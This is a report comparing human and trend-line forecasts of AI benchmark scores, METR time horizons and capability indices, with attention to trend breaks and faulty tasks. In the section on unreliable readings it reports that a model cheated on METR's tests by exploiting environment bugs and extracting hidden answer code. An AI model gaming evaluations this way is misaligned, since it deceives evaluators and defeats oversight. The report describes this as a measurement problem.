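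The other two benchmarks allow a rough estimate of a high-elicitation forecast for RE-Bench. Going from low to high elicitation adds 0.46 to the forecast logit on Cybench and 1.74 on SWE-bench Verified. With the ceiling of 1.67 that Pimpale and colleagues used for RE-Bench, the same additions would raise the forecast from 0.73 to between 0.92 and 1.36. The outcome of 1.13 is near the middle of this range. This estimate was made in hindsight, and its range is too wide to be of much use as a forecast, but it shows that the error of 0.40 may come mostly from the assumption about elicitation.

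*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives a second dated statistical forecast for RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-curve with a floor of 0 to the record scores, including those from many attempts at the same task. Because the true ceiling is unknown, they drew it at random from a bell curve centred on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The curve reaches 1.5, the score at which they treated the benchmark as nearly solved, in 2026. Changing the ceiling by 0.25 moves that date by about half a year.

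They gave no figure for the end of 2025, but one can be estimated from a curve with a ceiling of 2.0 that starts at 0.61 at the end of 2024. If the curve reaches 1.5 in the middle of 2026, it passes through about 1.22 at the end of 2025, which would be an error of 0.09. If it doesn't reach 1.5 until the end of 2026, the estimate is 1.07. If it reaches 1.5 in January 2026, the estimate is close to 1.5, which would have been a large error.

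Lifland and Jurkovic published in April 2025, so they knew slightly more than the survey respondents. METR had reported no new record in the first quarter, and they took this as a sign that their curve rose a little too fast. They also mention a paper, apparently the one by Pimpale and colleagues, that forecasts a score of 1 in 2027, and they think its data probably made its forecasts too low.

The outcome is less certain than the survey's tiny error suggests. It comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if they had been tested. If so, the median forecast was too low.

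### Two benchmarks without a statistical forecast

Nobody seems to have published a dated statistical forecast of the 2025 scores on FrontierMath or OSWorld. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, which made it the survey's most accurate percentage forecast, but this was partly luck. Epoch AI reports that the median before o3's announcement was around 30% too low and the median afterwards around 10% too high. These must be percentage points, since o3's score of 24% had already exceeded the earlier median. The two groups therefore expected roughly 11% and 51%, and the combined median was accurate because it fell between them.

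A trend line would not have helped much. Before o3, the benchmark was about a month old and the record was 2%. o3 raised it to 24% within weeks, and a line through the logits of those two scores reaches nearly 100% long before the end of 2025. Epoch AI's reviewer made a similar but smaller error. In May 2025 he expected the score to pass 50% comfortably by the end of the year. He now thinks he gave too much weight to o3's jump.

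He had also reasoned that a model that could solve most of the graduate-level problems might score close to 75%, since about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level. But the levels didn't separate the problems that AI systems could solve from those they couldn't, partly because a system can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

For OSWorld, the survey form lists enough scores to extrapolate a trend in hindsight. GPT-4 scored 12.24% in April 2024, and the record at the end of that year was 24.5%. A straight line in logits through these two scores reaches about 54% at the end of 2025 if the second score dates from December, or 70% if it dates from October. The survey's forecast of 60% lies between the two, and all three are below the actual score of 72.6%.

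Respondents who expected high scores on OSWorld tended to see its tasks as engineering problems that more effort would solve. Those who expected low scores thought the tasks required understanding images, a weakness of language models. Epoch AI considers this argument overstated, because a system can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface. The benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks during the year, so the starting score and the outcome aren't strictly comparable.

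A few people also answered the survey's questions on Metaculus. In late February 2025, with three to five forecasters per question, the site's medians were 62.3% for Cybench, 1.01 for RE-Bench, 52.3% for OSWorld and 14% for FrontierMath. The Cybench median is almost the same as the survey's. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was 77.3% with four forecasters and 94.2% with ten, which shows that medians from so few people are unreliable.

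### The reasons people gave

Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the low forecasts on Cybench, based on a few dozen respondents' explanations of their answers. Some respondents said that the benchmark was hard and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Others thought that developers would avoid reporting high scores because strong results on a cybersecurity test could attract scrutiny. However, Anthropic published the score that resolved the question.

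Neglecting the trend can explain only a small part of the survey's error, because the statistical forecast followed a trend and still missed by 16 points. Cybench scores rose faster than either method predicted.

On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that programming tasks suit reasoning models and that developers work hard on this test. Anthropic often lists the test first in its model announcements, and some developers employ people specifically to raise the score. Respondents also pointed out that o3 had already reached 72% and that benchmark scores tend to rise quickly on the steep part of the S-curve.

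The last argument is partly mistaken. With a ceiling of 100%, an S-curve is steepest at 50%, and its slope is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the score. The slope falls from about 81% of its maximum at a score of 72% to about 42% at a score of 88%. A forecaster who reasons from the S-curve should therefore expect percentage-point gains to shrink from 72% onwards. A ceiling of 90% would make the slowdown sharper.

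Epoch AI still considers the respondents' arguments broadly right and finds it puzzling that the score didn't get closer to 90%. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario had predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, also describes progress on the benchmark as surprisingly slow. The fitted curve was too high, and so were the forecasts of people who reasoned from trends and people who reasoned from developers' incentives.

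Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 tended to give higher forecasts across the benchmarks, but they were not significantly more or less accurate than the others. Eli Lifland reports that his colleagues at the AI Futures Project did especially well on Cybench, but one of them did worst on SWE-bench Verified and two did worst on RE-Bench, each time because they predicted too much progress. Someone who expects fast progress everywhere will look skilful on the benchmarks that rise fastest, even though the same expectation leads to overestimates on the others.

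### How little three questions can show

The statistical forecast was closer on two of the three shared benchmarks, and the survey was closer on the other. With three questions and no ties, one method must be closer on at least two, so this result is no evidence that either is better. A method that gave the closer forecast on three-quarters of all questions would still be further off on two or more out of three about 16% of the time. Detecting an advantage that large with a standard significance test would take around 30 independent questions.

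The three questions aren't independent either. If general ability had grown much more slowly in 2025, both methods' forecasts would probably have been too high on all three.

The methods also overlap. Many respondents with middling RE-Bench forecasts had extended earlier rates of improvement, although they used different data and reached different numbers. Pimpale and colleagues had to use judgment to choose a measure of ability, a ceiling and a level of elicitation. On SWE-bench Verified, their forecast changes by 33 points between low and high elicitation, while the best forecasts of the two methods differ by only one point.

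## Expert forecasts for 2026 compared with trend lines

For 2026, an expert panel's forecast and a recent trend line differed by almost a factor of two on the same question. The expert forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025 and plans to run for three years.

The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For many questions, participants give several points of a distribution, such as the years by which they see a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of an event, and they can explain their answers in writing. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed the early rounds and found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other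 half from each expert's own uncertainty. The medians below therefore do not show the wide range of opinion.

Only some of the questions are about measured performance. Others are about data centres, hiring or AI's effect on society, and a few depend on the panel's own later opinion. One of these, which can't be answered by extrapolating past scores, is whether more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. A question about METR's time horizon is the best suited to comparison with a trend.

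### The 80% time horizon

METR's S-curve relates a model's chance of success to the length of a task, which is usually the geometric mean of the times that skilled contractors took to complete it:

P(success) = σ(β · log₂(h / t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Setting the probability to 80% and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h / 2^(1.39/β)

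If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Neither horizon is the time an agent spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR has published doubling times for the 50% horizon of 207 days (about seven months) for 2019–2025 and 89 days since 2024. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had grown about sixfold over the previous nine months, which is a doubling every three and a half months. METR finds very similar trends for the 80% horizon.

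### Experts and the slower trend

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

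There are about 8.4 months between 20 April and 31 December, so a horizon that starts at 1.5 hours and doubles every d months ends the year at 1.5 × 2^(8.4/d) hours. The table compares the medians with several of these trend lines, which were calculated for this report.

| Forecast | Hours at the end of 2026 | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 | – |
| Public median | 3 | 8.4 |
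| Expert median | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| Superforecaster median | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Seven-month trend | 3.4 | 7 |
| Four-month trend | 6.4 | 4 |
| 89-day trend | 10.9 | 2.9 |

The expert median matches the seven-month trend almost exactly, but this doesn't prove that the experts extended that trend. The same median would result if half of them expected hardly any progress and the other half expected a lot.

The experts' answers to a longer-range question make it less likely that they just extended the trend line. The median expert gave an even chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, while the slower, seven-month trend reaches it in September 2027. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes 1.2 doublings, so the two expert medians imply that growth will slow to one doubling roughly every three years. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028 and the public by 2037, both also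 later than that trend.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. A forecaster who accepted this argument could know the recent trend well and still predict less progress than the trend implies.

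The match also depends on where the line starts. METR plots horizons against release dates, and the model with the 1.5-hour record was already out when the survey opened. If it had come out two months earlier, the seven-month line would end the year at 4.2 hours and the four-month line at 9. But METR usually needs at least a week or two to test a model, so one released in late December might not count.

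### The first result and later estimates

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record was then above the public's median forecast, with almost eight months of 2026 left. It had to grow by another 10% to reach the expert median, which would take about four weeks if it doubled every seven months, or about two weeks if it doubled every four.

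This doesn't yet show that the faster trend was right. Records rise in jumps, and if no later model had beaten Mythos Preview, the experts would have missed by only 18 minutes. Measured in doublings, the expert median will be closer to the final record than the four-month trend as long as that record is below about 4.7 hours.

METR's testing capacity could also affect the result. In mid-August its tracker still had no entry later than 8 May, and it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published horizon. If METR doesn't measure the strongest models before the deadline, a low forecast can look accurate even if progress was fast.

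Estimates based on other benchmarks suggest that the horizon has passed 4.7 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's index of general capability. He compares estimates of this kind with data from inside two companies, where AI systems complete 80% of tasks that take people about 16 minutes (OpenAI, after his adjustments) or nine minutes (Google). The index-based estimates are 33 times as long for OpenAI (about nine hours) and 41 times as long for Google (about six hours).

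These are conversions from an index, not METR measurements, so they can't resolve the panel's question. They also extend the rule beyond the models used to derive it. Naam mainly argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI systems can do in real research work. This affects how people interpret a time horizon, but a forecast of the horizon can still be accurate.

METR published its newest results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results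 useful. A horizon based partly on such tasks may not be comparable with the 1.5-hour horizon the panel started from.

### Why the latest readings are unreliable

METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to put an upper limit on the model's time horizon, and by 2026 it was running out of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were designed to take people 16 hours or more. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

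Earlier models already had this problem. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Growth across that range would take about 15 months at a four-month doubling time, so the measurement is compatible with very different rates of progress. The 80% horizon of Mythos Preview is more reliable in one respect, because the suite covers tasks of around three hours much better than longer ones. But METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so errors on very long or very short tasks can still affect the 80% horizon.

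Cheating makes some results even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and on one task extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports that estimates of the model's 50% horizon range from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats these attempts. METR considers none of the estimates reliable.

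Equal doublings may not be equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes but rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from three to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the period when models moved through the two-to-30-minute range may predict too much growth from a starting point of 1.5 hours.

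Doubling times seem more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. An increase of that size would raise Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours to between 4 and 4.6 hours, above all three medians. It would presumably raise the starting record too, so the comparison between the slow and fast trends would change less than the number of hours. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger programmers had worked on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

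### Five programming problems out of 15

In late 2025, the panel also forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

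The institute concludes that the question will resolve at 33% or higher, so the median forecast missed by at least 19 points. A reader commented under the article that there were only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and the best earlier models had solved one each, or 7%. The experts were much too pessimistic, but a forecast of no change would have missed by at least 26 points.

A score of five out of 15 is weak evidence of how the model would do on a larger set. A standard 95% interval for its underlying success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. If the true rate were 14%, as the experts forecast for the year's best model, it would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time. The question also counts the best score from any model, which makes a high score by chance more likely. With ten independent attempts at that rate, the chance that at least one would reach five is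 almost 40%.

According to the same comment, the earlier models hadn't all solved the same problem. Together they had solved three, so GPT-5.2 raised the combined total by only two. This suggests that the rise from one to five exaggerates the improvement, but it doesn't make the expert forecast any more accurate, because the question counts a single model's score. No trend forecast seems to have been registered for this question, and scores of one out of 15 would have been a very unstable basis for extrapolation.

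### The AI Digest survey for 2026

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026, after the median forecasts in the 2025 edition came close to the actual results on several benchmarks. According to Eli Lifland, the new survey covers benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and uplift, or how much AI improves people's performance. It closed on 25 January 2026, a few days before METR published the 89-day doubling time. AI Digest doesn't appear to have published the 2026 median forecasts yet, and the questions can't be resolved before the year ends.

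Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* is a play-money prediction market. In March 2026, its odds implied a median doubling time of about 3.9 months. They put the chance of a doubling time longer than 6.5 months at only 8%, although the panel's medians a few weeks later implied about seven months.

The market question resolves by a line fitted to several models, whereas the panel forecast a single record. The gap is still large enough to show that human forecasters didn't consistently favour the slower trend.

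Trend estimates published around the same time were closer to the market. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. They didn't register a forecast for the panel's question, but starting from 1.5 hours, those doubling times give 5.5 to 6.4 hours at the end of the year.

The market's rules allow a new set of METR tasks only if it is a clear successor in which tasks of the same length are about equally difficult. METR's November update makes this condition important, because people may disagree about whether an open-ended research task is as difficult as a software task that takes the same time.

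## Changes in model building that break fitted curves

All the trend lines for 2026 project progress at a pace measured in the past. That pace may not hold when developers start building models in a new way. Statisticians use the term "structural break" for a lasting change in a trend's level, slope or ceiling. One unusually good model isn't a break if later models return to the old line.

### Four kinds of break

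| Kind of break | Example | Forecasts it damages most |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in level | A new method adds 5 points at once, then progress continues at the old pace | Lines through the last few records, which treat the jump as the new pace |
| Change of slope | Progress becomes twice as fast | Lines fitted to many years of data |
| Change of ceiling | Models learn to read images, and a fifth of the test's tasks contain one | S-curves with a fixed ceiling |
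| Input that loses its meaning | Developers improve models without more pretraining compute | Curves fitted to training compute |

Soon after a trend breaks, a jump in level and a change of slope can look the same. Suppose an index has been rising by 1 point a month. If it jumps by 5 points and then resumes its old pace, the line fitted before the break is 5 points too low from then on. If its pace doubles instead, the line's error grows by 1 point a month, reaching 5 points after five months and 17 after 17 months. A forecaster who sees a single new record five months after the break can't tell which happened, but the two possibilities differ by 12 points a year later.

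In the example with images, a text-only model can't score above 80%, so an S-curve with an 80% ceiling fits the early data well. Once models can process images, that curve is wrong however well the forecaster estimates its slope. A two-step forecast has the same problem when it converts ability into a score, even if its forecast of ability is right.

Forecasts based on release dates are least affected when an input no longer measures what it used to, because a date is a proxy for every cause of progress. Matrix completion uses neither dates nor compute, but it becomes less accurate if a new training method changes which benchmark scores are correlated.

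### How reasoning models raised scores

The clearest recent case is the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and announced o3 that December.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text. Developers then turn it into a reasoning model by adding reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training makes reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The finished model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers a question, so it can try several approaches and correct its mistakes. The extra training and the longer answers both take computation that isn't counted as pretraining compute.

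The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained model as its ordinary model V3, so the two allow a fairly clean comparison. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1, or 18% more. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 18 minutes for V3 and 27 minutes for R1, an increase of 46%. The intervals around the two estimates overlap a lot, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

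It is also unclear which change in model building mattered most, because, as Epoch AI points out, heavier reinforcement learning, more computation at answer time and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. The three measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Its fourth measure, the machine learning tasks with only five attempts, showed no break. This may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on work under such tight limits, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data on that measure and could have missed a change.

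### Sudden rises on single benchmarks

On FrontierMath, o3 raised the record from 2% to 24% within weeks, and the record reached 40.7% by the end of 2025. In logits, the record rose 2.7 in those weeks and only 0.8 over the following year, so the change was mostly a jump in level.

Part of the jump may come from a change in who ran the tests. OpenAI reported the 24% from its own tests, while Epoch AI, which also measured the 40.7%, got a best result of about 18.7% for o3. Using 18.7% as the middle score gives gains of 2.4 and 1.1, still a large jump followed by much slower progress.

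Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, rose later. The record went from 3.0% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026, a gain of 5.2 in logits over nine months. Reasoning models had been available for eight months by May 2025, so a forecaster who concluded then that the new method didn't help on these puzzles would have been badly wrong. Scores on the later ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster.

The rise on ARC-AGI-2 could have happened while general ability grew steadily, because on a benchmark with a steep S-curve, steady growth can take models from solving almost no tasks to solving most of them. Two scores aren't enough to tell whether this happened or developers found a method that worked especially well on these puzzles. In either case, a curve fitted to the benchmark's own scores in May 2025 would have failed, because those scores were all near the flat bottom of the S-curve.

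### When training compute stops predicting scores

OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The company focused on post-training a smaller model. Each previous GPT model was roughly 100 times as large as the one before. If GPT-5 had followed this pattern, its pretraining would have taken about 10²⁷ operations, by the calculation in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

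The effect on a fitted curve can be estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general measure of ability. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored 125.8. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute and scored 137.2, so a line through the two scores rises 11.4 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute assumed for GPT-5 (operations) | Forecast index score |
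|---|---|
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ (Epoch AI's central estimate) | 131 |
| 2 × 10²⁶ (the top of Epoch AI's range) | 137 |
| 10²⁷ (the old pattern) | 145 |

GPT-5 scored 150.0. A forecaster who wrongly expected OpenAI to use 10²⁷ operations would therefore have come closer to this score than one who knew the real number of operations.

The relation between pretraining compute and scores still seems to hold for models built in the old way. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimates this relation from eight Llama 3 models and finds that GPT-4.5 does at least as well as its compute predicts. GPT-5 scores far higher than the relation predicts because OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve it.

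Compute curves also drifted before reasoning models appeared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of ability fell about sixfold a year, although estimates from different Llama families range from no change to a fiftyfold fall. A forecaster can allow for steady drift with a yearly correction. A new training method is harder to allow for, because earlier data don't show how much it will help.

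### An example with the Epoch Capabilities Index

A general index might be less vulnerable to such changes than a single benchmark. The simplest test is to extend a straight line through two models' scores. The line from GPT-4 (125.8 in March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0 in June 2024) predicts about 134 for August 2025, but GPT-5 scored 150.0, 16 points higher. The line from o1-preview (135.9 in September 2024) to GPT-5 predicts about 167 for September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

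The end points in this comparison were chosen in hindsight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't hold the record in June 2024, because Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 132.3 a month earlier. A line from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro predicts 139 for August 2025, which misses by 11 points instead of 16.

The next table uses more of the records in Epoch AI's data. All the lines were calculated for this report, using least squares where there are more than two records.

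| Records used | Forecast for August 2025 | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine records from December 2021 to May 2024 | 140 | 149 |
| o1-mini and o1 (September and December 2024) | 156 | 180 |
| o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 (to April 2025) | 150 | 166 |
| All 13 records up to April 2025 | 146 | 156 |
| Outcome | 150.0 | 167 |

(The table starts the new trend with o1-mini because it came out on the same day as o1-preview and scored slightly higher.)

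Epoch AI fixes the index's scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so the data determine only how large other differences are relative to that 20-point gap. The score rose about a fifth as much in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as in the 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

GPT-4's score is very uncertain, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. The line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would predict 144 for August 2025 if GPT-4's score were at the bottom of that range, and would slope downwards if it were at the top.

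Epoch AI also re-estimates the index as new results come in. In one edition, o1-preview scores 135.2 instead of 135.9, which raises the forecast for September 2026 from 167 to 168. That difference is trivial, but a forecaster in 2024 would not have had these exact scores or the later benchmarks that helped determine them.

### How far to trust a curve after a break

These results support a pessimistic conclusion, though not the only possible one, that mechanical forecasts can't be trusted when they matter most. The line through the nine older records predicted less than half of the gain between May 2024 and August 2025. Switching to the new trend as soon as o1 came out would have produced a forecast for September 2026 that was 13 points too high.

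The optimistic conclusion is that a general index absorbs much of the disruption and soon settles into a new trend. By mid-April 2025, seven months after o1-preview, forecasts based on the four reasoning records came within a point of both later outcomes. An index combines many benchmarks, and a new method raises their scores at different times, so sudden rises such as the one on FrontierMath partly average out.

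The optimistic reading fits the index better, at least for forecasts about a year ahead. But its success depends on discarding the nine older records, a choice the forecaster would have had to make in April 2025. Keeping all 13 records lowers the forecast for September 2026 by 10 points. A rule such as using only the past 12 months of data could automate the choice, but a window that short would usually contain very few records.

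The backtest described earlier from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also supports the optimistic reading. Its line, fitted at the start of September 2024, underestimated the following year only slightly. The nine-record line does worse, probably because the two lines use different models and start at different times.

The pessimistic reading is more convincing for single benchmarks, because an accurate forecast of the index in May 2025 would not have shown that ARC-AGI-2 was about to rise by 82 points.

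### How soon the data reveal a break

The nine older records lie up to 6 points from the line fitted to them, so a standard 95% prediction interval for August 2025 runs from about 127 to 153, which includes GPT-5's 150.0. Gemini 3 Pro's 154.0 in November 2025 is also inside its interval. GPT-6 Astra's 167 is above its interval of 134 to 164, but it came two years after o1-preview.

A run of scores above the fitted line gives an earlier warning of a break in the trend than any single score. The first four records set by reasoning models were all 4 to 9 points above the old line. However, records are not independent evidence, since each has to beat the one before.

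*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how quickly its method could detect a break in simulated data. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months if the acceleration affected every model. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half to four times the usual level made detection take about four times as long.

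The method also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations without acceleration. Suppose the pace really doubles in 20 out of 100 periods and the method catches every case. It will also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so only about 40% of its alarms will be real. On the historical data, it found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in 2024, just below the threshold of 2. The researchers treat the method as a way to flag possible breaks for further investigation.

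Even with data up to December 2025, the evidence that the pace increased is not overwhelming. Epoch AI compared a single straight line with two connected lines on 17 records. The connected lines fitted better, even after a penalty for their extra parameters, but the single line still did better in 10% to 20% of random resamples of the data, depending on the penalty. The 90% interval for the increase in pace is 1.3 to 3.1 times.

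Something other than reasoning may have started the acceleration. Epoch AI's best estimate for the date of the break is 8 April 2024, and its 90% interval ends on 19 August, several weeks before o1-preview came out. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* makes a similar point about METR's time horizons, whose faster trend starts around February or March 2024 and includes several models without built-in reasoning.

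The early date could also come from Epoch AI's fitting method, which required the lines to meet. Suppose an index rises by 1 point a month for ten months, jumps by 5 points, and then rises by 2 points a month. The later line, extended backwards, meets the earlier one at month 5, so a fit that allows no jump will tend to date the break too early. Epoch AI's later analysis allowed a jump and found both a one-off gain for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep.

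METR's horizons and Epoch AI's index both began rising faster in 2024, but they may not be independent evidence of an acceleration. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that both could share a measurement artefact, because developers influence which benchmarks exist and train their models with those benchmarks in mind. Epoch AI also notes in *Capabilities Index* that real accelerations may be more gradual than a method with a single break assumes.

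### Signs of another break since late 2025

After its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, METR reported in November 2026 that the company's progress had sped up again. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of the capabilities index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. It attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

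If that is right, the break has a different cause from the one in 2024, but it would make the same kinds of forecast wrong. A curve fitted to compute would miss the extra progress, and a line fitted to dates over a long window would be too low.

The public record doesn't clearly show the acceleration. GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 was almost exactly on the line from o1-preview to GPT-5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old pace, but that its unreleased models rule this out.

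Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warns that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would make a return to normal progress look like an acceleration.

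### Forecasts made before the breaks

The registered forecasts covered so far show little sign that people anticipated reasoning models. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters, as groups, each gave the Olympiad gold-medal result of July 2025 less than a 10% probability, though some individuals may have expected it.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey had an easier task, because o1-preview had been out for more than two months when the survey opened. They had seen the new kind of model, but their low FrontierMath forecasts before o3's announcement show that they did not foresee how much it would improve on this benchmark.

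Pimpale and colleagues warned that models like o1 might make their forecasts too low. The warning was correct for Cybench, but their SWE-bench Verified forecast was already too high, so raising every forecast in response would have made that one worse.

Forecasts of the possible second break were also too low, if METR's estimate is right. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. thezvi was not surprised by the result, but that is much weaker evidence of foresight than a numerical forecast recorded in advance.

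## Errors that come from benchmarks and resolution rules

Even someone who had foreseen reasoning models could have missed a benchmark score by 10 points or more, because a score also depends on whether the test's tasks are sound, on the software around the model and on who runs the test. These errors affect surveys and fitted curves alike, since both are judged against the same published score.

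### Faulty tasks on SWE-bench Verified

A system solves a SWE-bench Verified task if its code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests require an implementation detail that a correct solution doesn't need. One task's tests reject any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description. In another 26, the tests check for things the description leaves out, such as two additional bugs in a task whose description covers only one.

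The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, which were those o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty tests make models fail, so faulty tasks are overrepresented among them. If the other 362 tasks are all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark is 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. Some of the 362 may be faulty too, but o3 solved them reliably anyway, so they don't lower scores.

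Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain (2025) had published a lower estimate in Epoch AI's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They found 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, checked 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 6% of the whole benchmark would be faulty, or 10% if the rate also holds for tasks that only one or two of the systems solved. They settled on a range of 5–10%. Surprisingly, OpenAI's engineers found flaws in a larger share of the tasks they checked, even though Brand and Denain had judged strictly to get an upper bound. The two teams may have disagreed about how much a task description has to spell out.

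The next table shows the ceiling each estimate implies if models fail every faulty task. The last column repeats the earlier two-point forecast without o3 for the end of 2025.

| Faulty tasks | Ceiling | Actual score (80.9%) as a share of sound tasks | Two-point forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 81% | 95% |
| 5% | 95% | 85% | 91% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| 16.4% | 83.6% | 97% | 82% |

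The survey's median of 88% and the statistical forecast of 87% are both above the lowest ceiling. Whether they overestimated AI systems' ability depends on how many tasks are faulty. If 16.4% are faulty, both forecasts overestimated the score but underestimated the share of sound tasks AI systems would solve. If only 5% are faulty, they overestimated both the score and that share.

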